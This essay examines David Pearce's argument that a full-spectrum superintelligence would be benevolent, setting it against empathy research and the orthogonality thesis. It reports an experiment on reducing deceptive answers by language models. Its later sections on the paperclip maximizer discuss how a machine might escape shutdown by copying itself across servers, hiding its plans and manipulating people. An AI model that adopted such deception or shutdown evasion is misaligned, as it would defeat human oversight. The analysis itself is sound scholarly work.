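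Instructions were not enough in every study. Jean Decety and colleagues scanned the brains of 121 prisoners in 2013 while they looked at photographs of painful accidents, such as a finger caught in a door. When the most psychopathic men imagined the accident happening to themselves, their brains responded in the usual way. When they imagined it happening to someone else, the response was abnormal, especially in how regions involved in emotion worked together with regions involved in valuing and deciding. Being told to imagine another person's pain may differ from being told to feel with him, and photographs may be less engaging than films. The scans measure blood flow, so none of these studies can establish that a man felt what the victim felt.

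Still, the studies separate some abilities that Pearce treats as one. A person can apparently know what others see or feel without sharing it, and the capacity to share it may go unused. If Meffert and her colleagues are right, it is more accurate to say that psychopaths usually don't represent their victims' pain than that they can't. Pearce can answer that a full-spectrum superintelligence would represent everyone's pain all the time. But he also expects such minds to rewrite their own source code, so he would have to explain why they wouldn't give themselves the ability to turn this off.

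### Bloom's case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks we should want less affective empathy. In *Against Empathy* (2016) he compares it to a spotlight, because it focuses on one person and leaves out everyone else. We feel it most readily for people who are close to us, attractive or similar to ourselves. It also doesn't grow with the number of people suffering. A whole country may care about one child trapped in a well, while hardly anyone reacts to a statistic about thousands of children.

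One of Bloom's main pieces of evidence is an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues. They told people about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for a treatment that would relieve her pain. The participants could move her to the front, ahead of children who needed the treatment more or had waited longer. Most people declined. But when the researchers first asked people to imagine how Sheri felt, most moved her up. They had taken her perspective and wanted to help her, but other children would have suffered as a result.

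Bloom favours compassion, by which he means caring about people and wanting them to do well without sharing what they feel. He cites the neuroscientist Tania Singer, whose team found that training in empathy made people more distressed when they watched films of suffering, while training in compassion gave them warmer feelings and made them more inclined to help. Pearce holds that shared feeling comes before the wish to help. If Bloom is right, people can want to help without sharing the feeling, and may be more willing to if they don't share it. Bloom objects less to cognitive empathy, which he considers useful to good and bad people alike.

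Pearce's slides probably predate Bloom's book by five years, but they contain an answer to much of it. Pearce agrees that human social intelligence is "biased, partial and selective", and he warns that "imperfect" empathetic intelligence is dangerous. He concludes that we need to remove the bias, so that a superintelligent mind would empathize with Sheri and with all the other children too. In the chapter, Pearce notes that even oxytocin, a hormone linked to trust, may strengthen bonds within a group and increase hostility to outsiders. So he wants both much greater empathy and much stronger systematic reasoning.

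This answers the complaint about favouritism well, at least for an ideal mind, but it is a weaker answer to Bloom's point about numbers. A mind that felt the pain of every child on the list would still have to decide whom to treat first, which would mean comparing how bad the pains were, how long each would last and how likely the treatment was to work. Pearce agrees, writing that a godlike superintelligence would "impartially weigh" all points of view. Bloom could reply that the weighing is what makes such a mind fair, and that a mind with reliable information about the pains could do it without feeling them. Pearce would deny that this information could be complete, for the reasons he gives about bats and agony.

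If partial empathy is dangerous and complete empathy is safe, as Pearce's reply implies, then building such a mind by adding empathy gradually may make things worse before it makes them better. A mind that felt the pain of every human but no other animal, for instance, might defend factory farming with unusual passion.

### Overlap between self and other in machines

Some AI researchers have tried to give machines a counterpart of empathy. Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at AE Studio, a software company, drew on research suggesting that people's brains respond in overlapping ways to their own experiences and other people's. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) argues that an agent must represent someone differently from itself to deceive them. The team therefore trained language models on pairs of nearly identical sentences, one about the model and one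 about a person called Bob, to make each model's internal activity more similar for the two.

They tested the result with a story in which a householder has a cheap object in one room and an expensive one in another, and doesn't want Bob, a burglar, to steal the expensive one. Bob asks the model which room the expensive object is in. A model that sent him to the wrong room counted as deceptive. Before the training, Mistral 7B, a small model, did this in 73.6 per cent of cases, and two larger models did it every time. Afterwards, the small model did it in 17.2 per cent of cases, and the larger ones in 9.3 and 2.7 per cent. The models lost little of their general ability.

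These are big changes, but the test was narrow and close to the training material, and all three models were much weaker than those in use two years later. The result can also be explained without increased honesty. A model asked where it would look for an expensive object will name the room that contains it. Training that makes "Bob" more like "you" could lead the model to give the same answer for Bob. It would then tell the truth because it had partly lost the distinction between its own goals and Bob's, which is how the self-other theory explains mirror-touch. The truthful answer in this story also helps the thief and harms the person who asked for protection, so it is a poor example of wanting to help.

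Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, suggested in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that it might be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares only about humans. His reason was that the AI would be sentient itself. He pointed to mirror neurons and to people's sympathy for animals. He thinks this sympathy arises because we model others with the same circuits we use to model ourselves, which is the most efficient way to do it.

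Sutskever builds the kind of machine that Pearce considers a zombie, yet his view comes very close to Pearce's. It is a conjecture, and he offered no experiment to support it. Efficiency might lead a machine to reuse its model of itself when it predicts people. It would then have something like the shared circuits that Meffert found in psychopathic offenders, who could use them when asked but mostly didn't. Neither Sutskever's remarks nor the experiments on overlap show that any machine feels what another being feels. Carauleanu and his colleagues measured similar patterns of activity and more truthful answers, and a system with no experiences could produce both. If Pearce is right about digital computers, Sutskever's machine could model itself and others with exactly the same circuits and still have no feelings to share.

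## From understanding suffering to caring about it

Even if Pearce is right that a superintelligent mind would feel every creature's pain as vividly as the creature does, that mind might still do nothing about it. Pearce's third claim is that it would try to end the suffering. This contradicts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, according to which almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

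Pearce doesn't set out his argument in steps, but his two main papers contain four.

1. Agony matters to whoever is in it, and a state that didn't matter to its subject wouldn't be agony.
2. So a mind that fully represents someone's agony represents it as mattering.
3. A mind that represents every subject fully and without bias has no ground for favouring its own feelings.
4. So it acts against all the suffering it can reach.

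### Pleasure and pain as the measure of importance

Pearce writes that "agony that doesn't inherently matter isn't agony", and he doubts that anyone could make sense of the thought "I'm in unbearable agony, but it doesn't matter". He generalises from agony to everything else, so he takes pleasure and pain to be nature's measure of importance. In his view, things that nobody enjoys or suffers from can matter only through their effects on how someone feels.

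He asks us to imagine a world physically identical to ours but without any experience. Surgeons there would still give general anaesthetics, because the zombies' bodies would behave exactly like ours, but the money would be wasted. Someone who fell into boiling oil would scream and thrash, but nothing bad would have happened.

This is good evidence that importance depends on sentience. It is weaker evidence that importance depends on pleasure and pain alone, because the zombies also lack every other experience. A woman whose son has died might refuse a pill that would make her happily forget him, and her refusal needn't be a mistake. But Pearce's argument for benevolence requires only that agony matters, and that nobody can fully know what agony is without knowing that it matters.

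A philosopher who thinks that nothing matters objectively will say that agony only seems important, and that it seems so because our ancestors survived by avoiding injury. Pearce answers with Romeo's line "He jests at scars, that never felt a wound", and says that people can doubt the importance of agony only while they aren't in it. That may be so, but a belief can be false even when the person holding it can't doubt it. For example, a man having a panic attack can't doubt that he is about to die, though he usually isn't. Pearce can reply that the man is mistaken about his heart, which is separate from his feeling of panic, while the badness of a pain is part of the pain itself.

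### A hand in the fire

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from what is the case to what people ought to do without explaining how one follows from the other. Critics can make the same complaint about Pearce. It may be a fact that a dog is in pain, but that fact alone does not seem to establish what anyone should do for the dog.

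Pearce replies that pain already contains an "ought", which he spells out as "I-ought-not-to-be-in-this-dreadful-state", so someone who pulls a hand out of the fire doesn't need to derive an "ought" from an "is". He says only that "perhaps" a superintelligence would extend this response to all the suffering it could reach.

The example isn't ideal, because the spinal cord starts to pull the hand away before the person feels any pain. People with a severed spinal cord may jerk a leg away from a pinprick they can't feel. A toothache that keeps you awake until you ring the dentist illustrates Pearce's point better, since the pain does seem to be what makes you act.

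Even then, an urgent feeling isn't always a good guide to what someone ought to do. To a smoker with a craving, the next cigarette feels very important. Pearce can fairly reply that the craving is unpleasant and that its unpleasantness matters. A larger difficulty is that a toothache motivates you to get your own tooth treated, but the example doesn't explain why you would pay for someone else's treatment.

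### Multiplying by zero

A small calculation shows what Pearce has to explain. Imagine an agent that scores every outcome with this formula:

score = paperclips + w × (welfare of others)

Welfare here is everyone else's total pleasure minus their total suffering, and w is how much the agent cares about one unit of it. The agent needs metal and can either tear down a hospital full of patients or mine an empty hill, which yields slightly less metal but harms nobody.

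| Plan | Paperclips | Welfare of others | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 0.1 | Score if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tear down the hospital | 1,000,000 | −500,000 | 1,000,000 | 950,000 | 500,000 |
| Mine the hill | 900,000 | 0 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 900,000 |

If w is zero, the agent tears down the hospital, even if it knows exactly how much the patients will suffer. Suppose it first estimated 300,000 units of suffering, then improved its science and arrived at the correct figure of 500,000. It would multiply either number by zero, so its choice wouldn't change.

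The agent might still find its knowledge useful. If it predicted that the patients' families would sabotage its factories and reduce its output by 150,000 paperclips, the hospital plan would score only 850,000 and it would mine the hill instead. But if it could keep the families from finding out, it would return to the hospital plan. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider instrumental motives of this kind and two other ways intelligence might make an agent kinder: lasting benevolent dispositions, and valuing human welfare for its own sake. They argue that each is either insufficient or unlikely to arise in a very intelligent AI unless its designers deliberately provide for it.

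Bostrom holds that an agent's intelligence does not determine w. Pearce has to deny that an agent could represent welfare perfectly and still have a w of zero. He grants that the scores in a program can play a role "functionally analogous to importance", but −500,000 is only a number about suffering. He thinks an agent that fully represented the patients' suffering would have to feel it, and that feeling it would make w positive.

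Feeling the patients' agony would give the agent a motive, but perhaps only a motive to numb itself. Suppose it could cut its link to the patients by giving up a thousand paperclips. It could then tear down the hospital without feeling their pain and finish with 999,000 paperclips, which is still better by its own standard than mining the hill.

Pearce can answer that cutting the link would stop an agent from being a full-spectrum superintelligence. That is true by his definition, but the agent may not care about remaining one. He needs an agent that objects to the patients' agony wherever it occurs, and w measures that objection. A surgeon who objected to patients' pain would make sure they had an anaesthetic, rather than just wear earplugs to avoid hearing them scream.

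### Pain that nobody minds

Some people with brain damage, often to a region called the insula, say they feel pain but don't mind it. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described this condition, pain asymbolia, in 1928. When they pricked one patient's palm, she smiled, said it hurt, and held her hand out further towards them.

She looks like a counterexample to Pearce's first step, since her pain apparently didn't matter to her. The philosopher Nikola Grahek argued in *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* (2001) that such patients have the sensation of pain without its unpleasantness. If so, Pearce can easily reply that they aren't in agony, because their pain has lost the hedonic tone that he thinks makes pain matter.

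In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) draws a similar distinction when he discusses the philosopher Sharon Street's variant of Parfit's man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays. Street's man feels pain on Tuesdays but is as indifferent to it then as the Buddha. Petersen thinks this man could sensibly book painful operations for Tuesdays, because throughout the week he wants to avoid the distress that pain normally causes rather than the pain itself.

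Colin Klein's explanation of asymbolia is harder for Pearce to accept. In *What Pain Asymbolia Really Shows* (2015), Klein points out that these patients also fail to react to threats that haven't hurt them yet. He concludes that they have lost a general concern for their own bodies, and that pain moves the rest of us only because we have that concern. If he is right, a mind could receive a perfect copy of your pain and be no more troubled than Schilder and Stengel's patient, because it never cared about your body.

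Pearce could insist that a copy without the suffering isn't perfect. That is reasonable, since the suffering is the part of your pain that you most want to end. But if a representation is full only when it includes suffering, he has to show that your pain troubles a mind before he can say that the mind represents it fully. He therefore can't use full representation to prove that the pain must trouble it.

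### The sadist

A sadist knows that his victim's pain matters to the victim, and he wants it for that reason. In the formula, his w is negative. At w = −1, the hospital plan scores 1,500,000, so a more accurate picture of the patients' suffering makes the plan more attractive to him. Petersen mentions a similar figure from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, a "coherent Caligula" who wants to maximise suffering and whose beliefs and plans are consistent with each other.

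Pearce would say that no human sadist fully feels what his victim feels, and he is surely right. The psychopathic offenders in the brain-scan studies aren't clear counterexamples, since they mostly seemed not to share other people's sensations without being prompted. A sadist who did share his victim's agony would have to enjoy himself in spite of it, and most would probably stop hurting the victim.

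But the shared pain would then deter cruelty as a fine does. It might stop a man from hurting people without making him wish them well. If someone else hurt them while he was out of range of their pain, he could still be glad to hear about it.

First-hand knowledge of suffering doesn't reliably make people protect even themselves from it. Someone who has passed a kidney stone knows what it was like, and drinking more water would make another one less likely, yet many such patients don't drink enough. Pearce could reply that a memory of pain is only a pale copy of it. But a mind meant to prevent suffering far into the future would then have a problem, because nobody can feel a pain that hasn't happened yet. The mind could simulate future agonies to represent them fully, but it would then be creating some of the suffering it was meant to prevent.

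### From my pain to everyone's

Pearce thinks that, with many exceptions, people seek happiness and avoid suffering. He quotes Pascal's remark that even those who hang themselves are seeking happiness. He warns against the fallacy of composition, which is assuming that whatever is true of each member of a group is true of the whole group. Each person may want to be happy without anyone wanting everybody to be happy. Pearce also cites Plato's remark that pleasure is the greatest incentive to evil. Critics have accused John Stuart Mill of committing this fallacy in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he argued that since each person's happiness is a good to that person, the general happiness is a good to all persons taken together.

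Pearce believes that an impartial grasp of every perspective avoids the fallacy. He calls self-centredness a delusion, the belief that the world centres on one's own existence, and a superintelligence wouldn't have such false beliefs. But an egoist needn't have them either. He may know that your toothache hurts as much as his and still ask the dentist to see him first because it's his tooth. A football supporter doesn't think the universe revolves around her team, and she would still want it to win even if she fully understood the other side's hopes.

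Petersen quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote that common sense treats the distinction between individuals as "real and fundamental". Andrés Gómez Emilsson rejects that distinction in a comment on Qualia Computing, posted under Pearce's *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, an excerpt from the chapter. He argues that a rational mind free of the belief in separate selves would aim at the well-being of all sentience.

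Other philosophers have tried to show that pain is bad, whoever has it, without relying on a theory of the self. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette argues in *The Feeling of Value* (2016) that badness is a felt quality of unpleasant experiences, and that we learn what it is by having them, much as we learn what red looks like by seeing it. Neil Sinhababu argues in *The Epistemic Argument for Hedonism* that we can tell by introspection that pleasure is good, just as we can tell that an experience of lemon yellow is bright. He trusts introspection more than our other ways of forming moral beliefs because those lead to widespread disagreement.

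If Rawlette or Sinhababu is right, Pearce has much of what he needs for his third step. A mind that recognised badness in its own pain could recognise the same quality in yours, and the pain being yours wouldn't make it less bad. A critic can answer that we learn from introspection only that we dislike pain.

Sinhababu is also a prominent defender of Hume's view that beliefs lead to action only in combination with a desire, and Bostrom cites him for it. So a philosopher can agree with Pearce that pleasure and pain are what matter, and also think that a superintelligence could know this and still make paperclips.

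### Must a moral judgement move you?

Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges something to be bad, or fully grasps its badness, necessarily has some motive against it. Internalists point out how odd it would be for someone torturing a cat to say that it is terribly wrong but feel no inclination to stop. Externalists deny that the connection is necessary and think the motive comes from something else, such as sympathy or a wish to be good. They point to people with severe depression, who may still believe they ought to help a friend but feel no inclination to do anything.

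Pearce needs a stronger view than ordinary internalism, because an agent can have a motive that its other motives outweigh. With w at 0.1, the agent in the example has a motive to spare the patients, but the hospital plan still scores 50,000 points higher. The agent mines the hill only if w is above 0.2. Bostrom likewise says that even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them.

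The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, challenge the orthogonality thesis without appealing to feeling. They argue that the standard case for AI danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that machines will surpass us concerns general intelligence, which covers everything people can think about, including ethics, while the orthogonality thesis concerns only instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching whatever goals one has. They ask why a Go-playing machine clever enough to see that it can't win if someone turns it off would never see that killing everyone is bad.

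The mathematician Olle Häggström replies that the machine could certainly consider the question. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he first supposes that "bad" means reducing the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. The machine would then agree that killing everyone is bad, but would probably respond "Yes, but so what", because it cares about winning at Go. It has accurate knowledge and a w of zero. If "bad" instead means bad by the machine's own standard, then killing everyone isn't bad when it doesn't make the machine lose any games, and a smarter machine would be less likely to believe falsely that it was.

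Häggström agrees with Bostrom that a paperclip maximizer would normally keep its goal, even after reflecting on it, but he describes exceptions. In one, a stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts that goal, and offer a permanent heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximizer would accept in order to secure the paperclips.

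He concedes that three views, if all true, would defeat most of this reasoning: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that discovering them would make it act accordingly. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and he is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out. He also admits to "a bit of circularity", since he assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, an assumption the Tall Order would undermine. He considers an intermediate possibility, suggested by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which machines that reflect on their goals settle on one of several stable ones, depending on where they start.

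Pearce's theory of pain tries to meet the Tall Order. In his theory, the badness of pain is the objective truth, and feeling pain is the way to discover it. The theory is weakest on action, because feeling a pain reliably motivates someone only to end that pain in themselves.

The philosopher Dung (2024) argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that people who expect realism and internalism to make a superintelligence moral misunderstand what internalism implies. One good reason to agree is that internalism rules out a machine that sincerely judges murder to be wrong without having any motive against it, but allows one that never makes the judgement. An internalist can say that Häggström's Go player knows all about suffering but doesn't really judge anything to be bad. Pearce would say that it hasn't adequately represented anyone's suffering. These are different descriptions of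 what the indifferent machine lacks, and it remains possible under both.

Dung also discusses the simpler idea that smarter agents should be better at moral thinking, as they are at other kinds. He cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, were worse exceptions, having publicly supported Hitler in 1924. In any case, the orthogonality thesis is only that an agent can be intelligent without having good values. Humans have similar brains and mostly grow up with some concern for others, so a pattern among them is weak evidence about every possible mind.

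### Ethics without shared feeling

Petersen argues that a superintelligence might become ethical by making sense of its own goals. A machine meant to maximize paperclips would have to decide whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody can use because all the people and paper have been turned into clips. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so the machine has to work out what its final goal is. Petersen thinks it would look for the interpretation that fits best with everything else it believes and wants.

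Such a machine would expect its future versions to carry on its goal. By the same reasoning, it would see itself as carrying on the goals of the people who built it, who presumably wanted clips that hold paper. Even if its designer was a mad scientist, it would see her as carrying on other people's goals. Because software can copy itself and merge with other software, the machine would find no sharp line between one agent's goals and another's, and it would try to reconcile everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

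He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. His argument doesn't cover a machine whose goal is simple enough to specify completely, such as producing clips of one exact alloy, shape and size. It also relies on the machine adopting its designers' purposes once it knows them. A machine could understand those purposes without adopting them, just as a daughter can understand why her parents sent her to law school and still become a potter.

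Petersen's machine would weigh goals and Pearce's would weigh feelings, so they might treat the same individual differently. For example, Pearce's machine might give more weight than Petersen's to a hen in a battery cage, because she has strong feelings but few plans.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) objects to orthogonality on the grounds that intelligence and values evolved together. Pain, for example, signals possible harm, so an animal can change course before a mistake kills it. Values also determine what an animal notices, and without them it would have far too much to consider. Even a game of chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, allows roughly 4 × 10^88 sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Heylighen concludes that no intelligence in the real world could start from a value-neutral picture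 and then calculate what to do.

This supports Pearce's view that an intelligent agent needs some way to tell the important from the trivial, but not the idea that such an agent would be benevolent. Heylighen himself says that natural selection promotes selfishness, and a pain that evolved to protect one body gives whoever feels it no obvious reason to protect another. An agent's sense of relevance can also be very narrow. A chess program, for example, ignores nearly all of those sequences and selects the rest for their bearing on the game.

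Heylighen's account of large language models conflicts more directly with Pearce's. He thinks they feel nothing, because they have no fragile, living body to maintain, but still absorb human values from their training texts. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly continue with something like "morally wrong", because that is what people write. He therefore denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to language models, since they learn human knowledge and values at the same time.

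If Heylighen is right, a machine could acquire decent values without sharing anyone's pain, so Pearce's route to benevolence wouldn't be the only one. But a machine can write the correct sentence about killing regardless of the value of w that governs its actions. Bostrom also claimed only that an intelligent agent with terrible goals is possible. He can accept that training on ordinary human writing tends to produce better goals, since someone could still train a similar model on the writings of people who enjoy cruelty.

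## The case against the paperclip maximizer

Pearce developed his concept partly in reply to a forecast by Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. As Pearce summarises it, they expect a program to start improving its own code. Each version is better than the last at making further improvements, so the program surpasses human beings within months, or possibly minutes. People can't keep up because they can't copy themselves or quickly edit their own brains. If the program's only goal is to make paperclips, it then uses the Earth and everyone on it as material.

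Pearce makes two objections to the forecast of a paperclip maximizer. The first is that such a machine would be a savant, or a piece of malware, with a familiar human obsession. The second is that it would lose to people, who could outwit it or switch it off because it would have no mind with which to model other minds. Either objection could be true without the other; for example, a savant might still win.

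### A narrow goal and a narrow mind

In his 2012 chapter, Pearce says a machine that tries to fill the cosmos with paperclips would be "recognisably autistic rather than incomprehensibly alien". He uses "autistic" to describe a person absorbed in one narrow subject. He thinks many ideas of superintelligence resemble such a person, and he calls talk of exploding machine intelligence "just an anthropomorphic projection on our part".

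Nick Bostrom begins his paper on orthogonality by criticizing people who project human traits onto artificial minds. He borrows Yudkowsky's example of old magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and assumed that a giant insect would too. Bostrom argues that all human minds, even those of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, are close together in the space of possible minds. An artificial mind need not care about food, injury, offspring or its reputation. Someone who agrees with him could say that Pearce also projects a human trait when he expects a superintelligence to care about others.

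Both accusations are about how people got their ideas, so neither can settle what kinds of machine are possible. Even if Yudkowsky got the idea of the paperclip maximizer from a stamp collector, engineers might still be able to build the machine.

The word "savant" also fits poorly, because a calendar savant has a narrow ability, whereas the paperclip maximizer has a narrow goal. The entry *Orthogonality Thesis* in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to found, illustrates the difference with aliens who offer us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have "no special intellectual difficulty" working out how to make many. We would need to raise money, hire engineers, buy mines and win over the people who lived near them, so the job would use nearly every ability we have. The offer would change what we worked on without making us any less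 intelligent.

Pearce can fairly point out that the people in this example use their feelings to win over the neighbours. So Arbital's story shows only that planning for paperclips is no harder than planning for anything else. An unfeeling machine might still be worse than we are at parts of the plan.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis without relying on human planners. He argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist. One of his examples is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent, which considers every environment a computer could generate and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Its definition does not include feelings. But AIXI needs unlimited computing power, so nobody could build it, and Pearce could dismiss it as he dismisses the record of your mind hidden in the digits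 of pi. Armstrong therefore argues separately that superintelligent agents with almost any goal are physically possible, and that the agents people could build could also have almost any goal.

### Malware

Pearce also asks whether a program that rewrote itself would be a superintelligence or "just an unusually virulent form of polymorphic malware". Polymorphic malware is harmful software that changes its own code as it spreads to avoid detection by antivirus programs. Pearce makes the comparison because he thinks a digital computer has no unified self, and he asks what such a program could suppose it was improving.

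The program may not need to suppose anything to improve its code. It could try a change, measure how many paperclips a simulated factory made, and keep the change if the number went up. Natural selection, which also has no self, produced the eye in a similar way.

Calling a paperclip maximizer "malware" is not very reassuring. In 2017 a program called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian company's accounting software to businesses around the world, and the American government put the damage at about ten billion dollars. Smallpox, which has no goals, killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. Pearce himself acknowledges some danger, writing that "humans underestimate the risks of zombie infestation at our peril".

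Smallpox does support him in one respect, though. The virus couldn't anticipate vaccination, so doctors eventually wiped it out. People would also have a good chance of stopping an unfeeling machine if it were equally unable to anticipate what they would do.

### Does orthogonality depend on denying moral facts?

Pearce traces the paperclip scenario to what he calls MIRI's "antirealist metaethics", the view that value judgements can't be true or false. If no goal is really better than any other, an intelligent machine has no reason to prefer happiness to paperclips. He quotes David Hume's remark that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger.

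Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could hold even if there are objective moral facts and some beliefs can motivate by themselves, since an agent might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. He also suggests that a system could be so alien that it contains nothing like a belief or a desire, and that we might more neutrally call it an "optimization process".

Such a system sounds much like Pearce's zombie. Pearce holds that the badness of agony is an objective fact that a digital computer can never grasp. If he is right, that fact can't influence what the computer does. His moral realism therefore gives no protection against an unfeeling machine, and his theory of computers gives Bostrom an example of a planner that objective value could never influence.

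Pearce's description may fit some people who find the paperclip scenario plausible. But even if he persuaded all of them that moral facts exist, they could still worry about a paperclip maximizer.

### Super-optimisation

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis are often willing to give up the word "intelligence". Armstrong thinks it has too many connotations and that "efficiency" might be a better term. In an online discussion among effective altruists, one participant granted that a full-spectrum superintelligence might well be good by default. He said the danger was "super-optimisation" or "super-capability", by which he meant a blind process that has no experiences and, given its initial goals, no inclination to get any.

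A paperclip maximizer that expected feelings to make it care about people would have a strong reason not to acquire them, since they would change its goal. This lack of inclination matters because Pearce could otherwise hope that a clever enough machine would notice a gap in its knowledge and give itself feelings to fill it.

A participant who was sympathetic to Pearce didn't object to the new name, but answered that the ability to simulate a world through several senses had been very useful in evolution. He therefore doubted that a process without it could threaten humanity before people noticed and stopped it. This is Pearce's practical objection, and it doesn't depend on which name is used.

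The change of name also creates a problem for Pearce's critics. People readily believe that a "superintelligence" would be good at everything, including handling people, but a "super-optimiser" sounds like something that runs a factory. Anyone who prefers that name has to show that optimising power extends to bluffing, bargaining and hiding one's intentions.

### Switching it off at the mains

In "Humans and Intelligent Machines", Pearce points out that nothing prevents a thug from shooting an Einstein in his study. In the same way, a simple-minded person who disliked computers could switch off a super-Watson at the mains. (Watson was the IBM computer that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011.) To threaten life on Earth, Pearce argues, the machine would have to watch people everywhere and persuade them "in real time to protect its power-source". He thinks it couldn't calculate what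 they would do, because the problem is too hard for any real computer.

Pearce makes the same point with a parable. Suppose we discovered that our universe was a simulation on somebody's computer. To take over the world outside, we would have to understand the minds of the people running it, get past whatever kept us in, and induce them to build copies of us. Pearce compares a machine uprising to the characters in a shooting game persuading the player to manufacture them. He admits that such scenarios are hard to rule out entirely, but considers the obstacles almost incomprehensibly large.

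The parable makes the machine's task look harder than it is. Unlike a character in a game, who has no access to the player's room, a program that answers a company's email, orders its supplies and receives pictures from its cameras has access to the outside world. Its chips are also in the same physical world as we are, so it doesn't have to cross from one level of reality to another.

An off switch also works only on a machine that people can find. Bostrom notes that software agents could easily make exact duplicates of themselves, and Pearce lists easy copying among the advantages of software. Suppose the paperclip maximizer had copies on rented servers in thirty countries. Somebody would have to find the copies and convince their hosts to shut them down, including hosts that profited from them. People would also have to know that they should shut the machine down, just as a thug who could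 easily shoot Einstein would still need a reason to do it.

Pearce writes that a rogue machine would be vulnerable to "the high cunning of our transhuman descendants" as well as to our own low cunning. By his own timetable, however, those descendants may arrive too late. He opens the 2012 chapter by observing that genetic evolution is slow and progress in artificial intelligence is fast, and he expects inherited improvements to build up over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. He thinks adults might edit their own genes later this century, but even that would be far slower than a change that takes months.

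Other software is a better source of help. Pearce suggests that people assisted by AI could manage threats from unfriendly machines, which is a good reason to doubt that one program would quickly defeat everyone. This argument depends on the helpers being nearly as capable as the hostile program and staying loyal. Pearce and his critics agree that a machine would need to predict people, and probably persuade them, to keep its power supply.

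### Can an unfeeling machine predict people?

Pearce explains why a machine would be bad at this using a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking the physical stance towards something means predicting it from its physical make-up and the laws of nature, while taking the intentional stance means predicting it from what it believes and wants. Chess players use the intentional stance to predict an opponent's next move, rather than working it out from the chemistry of his brain. In his slides on empathetic superintelligence, Pearce rightly says that a machine incapable of the intentional stance "would be crippled intelligence".

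But he also assumes that a computer without feelings has to fall back on the physical stance, and Dennett's account gives no reason to think so. In the experiment with the two dolls, Sally still thinks her marble is in the basket after Anne has moved it to the box. A program can store one entry for where the marble is and another for where Sally believes it is. If it also stores that Sally wants the marble, it can predict she will look in the basket. It has then taken the intentional stance towards her, in a very simple way, without needing to feel anything.

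Real people are much harder to predict than Sally, and Pearce gives two reasons why their behavior might be impossible to calculate. One is chaos, in the technical sense that a tiny difference at the start can produce a large difference later. This is a serious obstacle to forecasting a society decades ahead. But it hampers humans too, and a general can win a battle he couldn't have forecast if he adjusts to events faster than his enemy does.

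Pearce considers the other reason worse. People can react to predictions about themselves, so a prediction may make itself false. Suppose a candidate's supporters stay at home when the polls look good, and his share of the vote follows this rule:

result = 60 − 0.2 × forecast

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a forecaster who knows how people will react to a public forecast can often find one that comes true. For example, a candidate might get 48 per cent of the vote if a pollster announces 60, but exactly 50 if she announces 50. Sometimes no such forecast exists. If Fred always does the opposite of what you tell him he will do, you can't correctly tell him whether he will catch the bus. You can still predict it correctly if you keep the prediction to yourself, as a machine with hostile plans presumably would.

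### What Pearce and Gómez Emilsson concede

In the printed chapter, Pearce qualifies the practical charge almost as soon as he makes it. He advises staying agnostic about whether unfeeling robots will ever match our mind-reading, but if we don't know whether they will, it is hard to be confident that we would outwit them. He adds that people could train machines to manipulate others on their behalf, so a machine might learn to deceive for its owner before it had any use for deception of its own.

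Pearce also admits that it is tempting to extrapolate from Watson and from Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Neither needed a mind to win. He replies that unfeeling machines can't outdo us in everything that matters, because minds are among the things that matter. This is a good answer to the claim that a machine could do absolutely everything, but it does little to answer the narrower claim that a machine could take over the world.

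Pearce makes his largest concession in the passage on benevolence, where he imagines an unfeeling robot programmed to convert the world's matter and energy into "utilitronium", matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible, or "dolorium", matter arranged to feel as much suffering as possible. The robot would do this "without the slightest insight into the significance of what it was doing". Pearce calls this "at least a notional risk". But to turn the world into dolorium, a machine would have to overcome everybody who tried to stop it. It would also have to produce feelings, which is harder in one way than making paperclips, because the machine couldn't check the results for itself. It would need a recipe from beings that could feel, or a science of the brain good enough to do without one.

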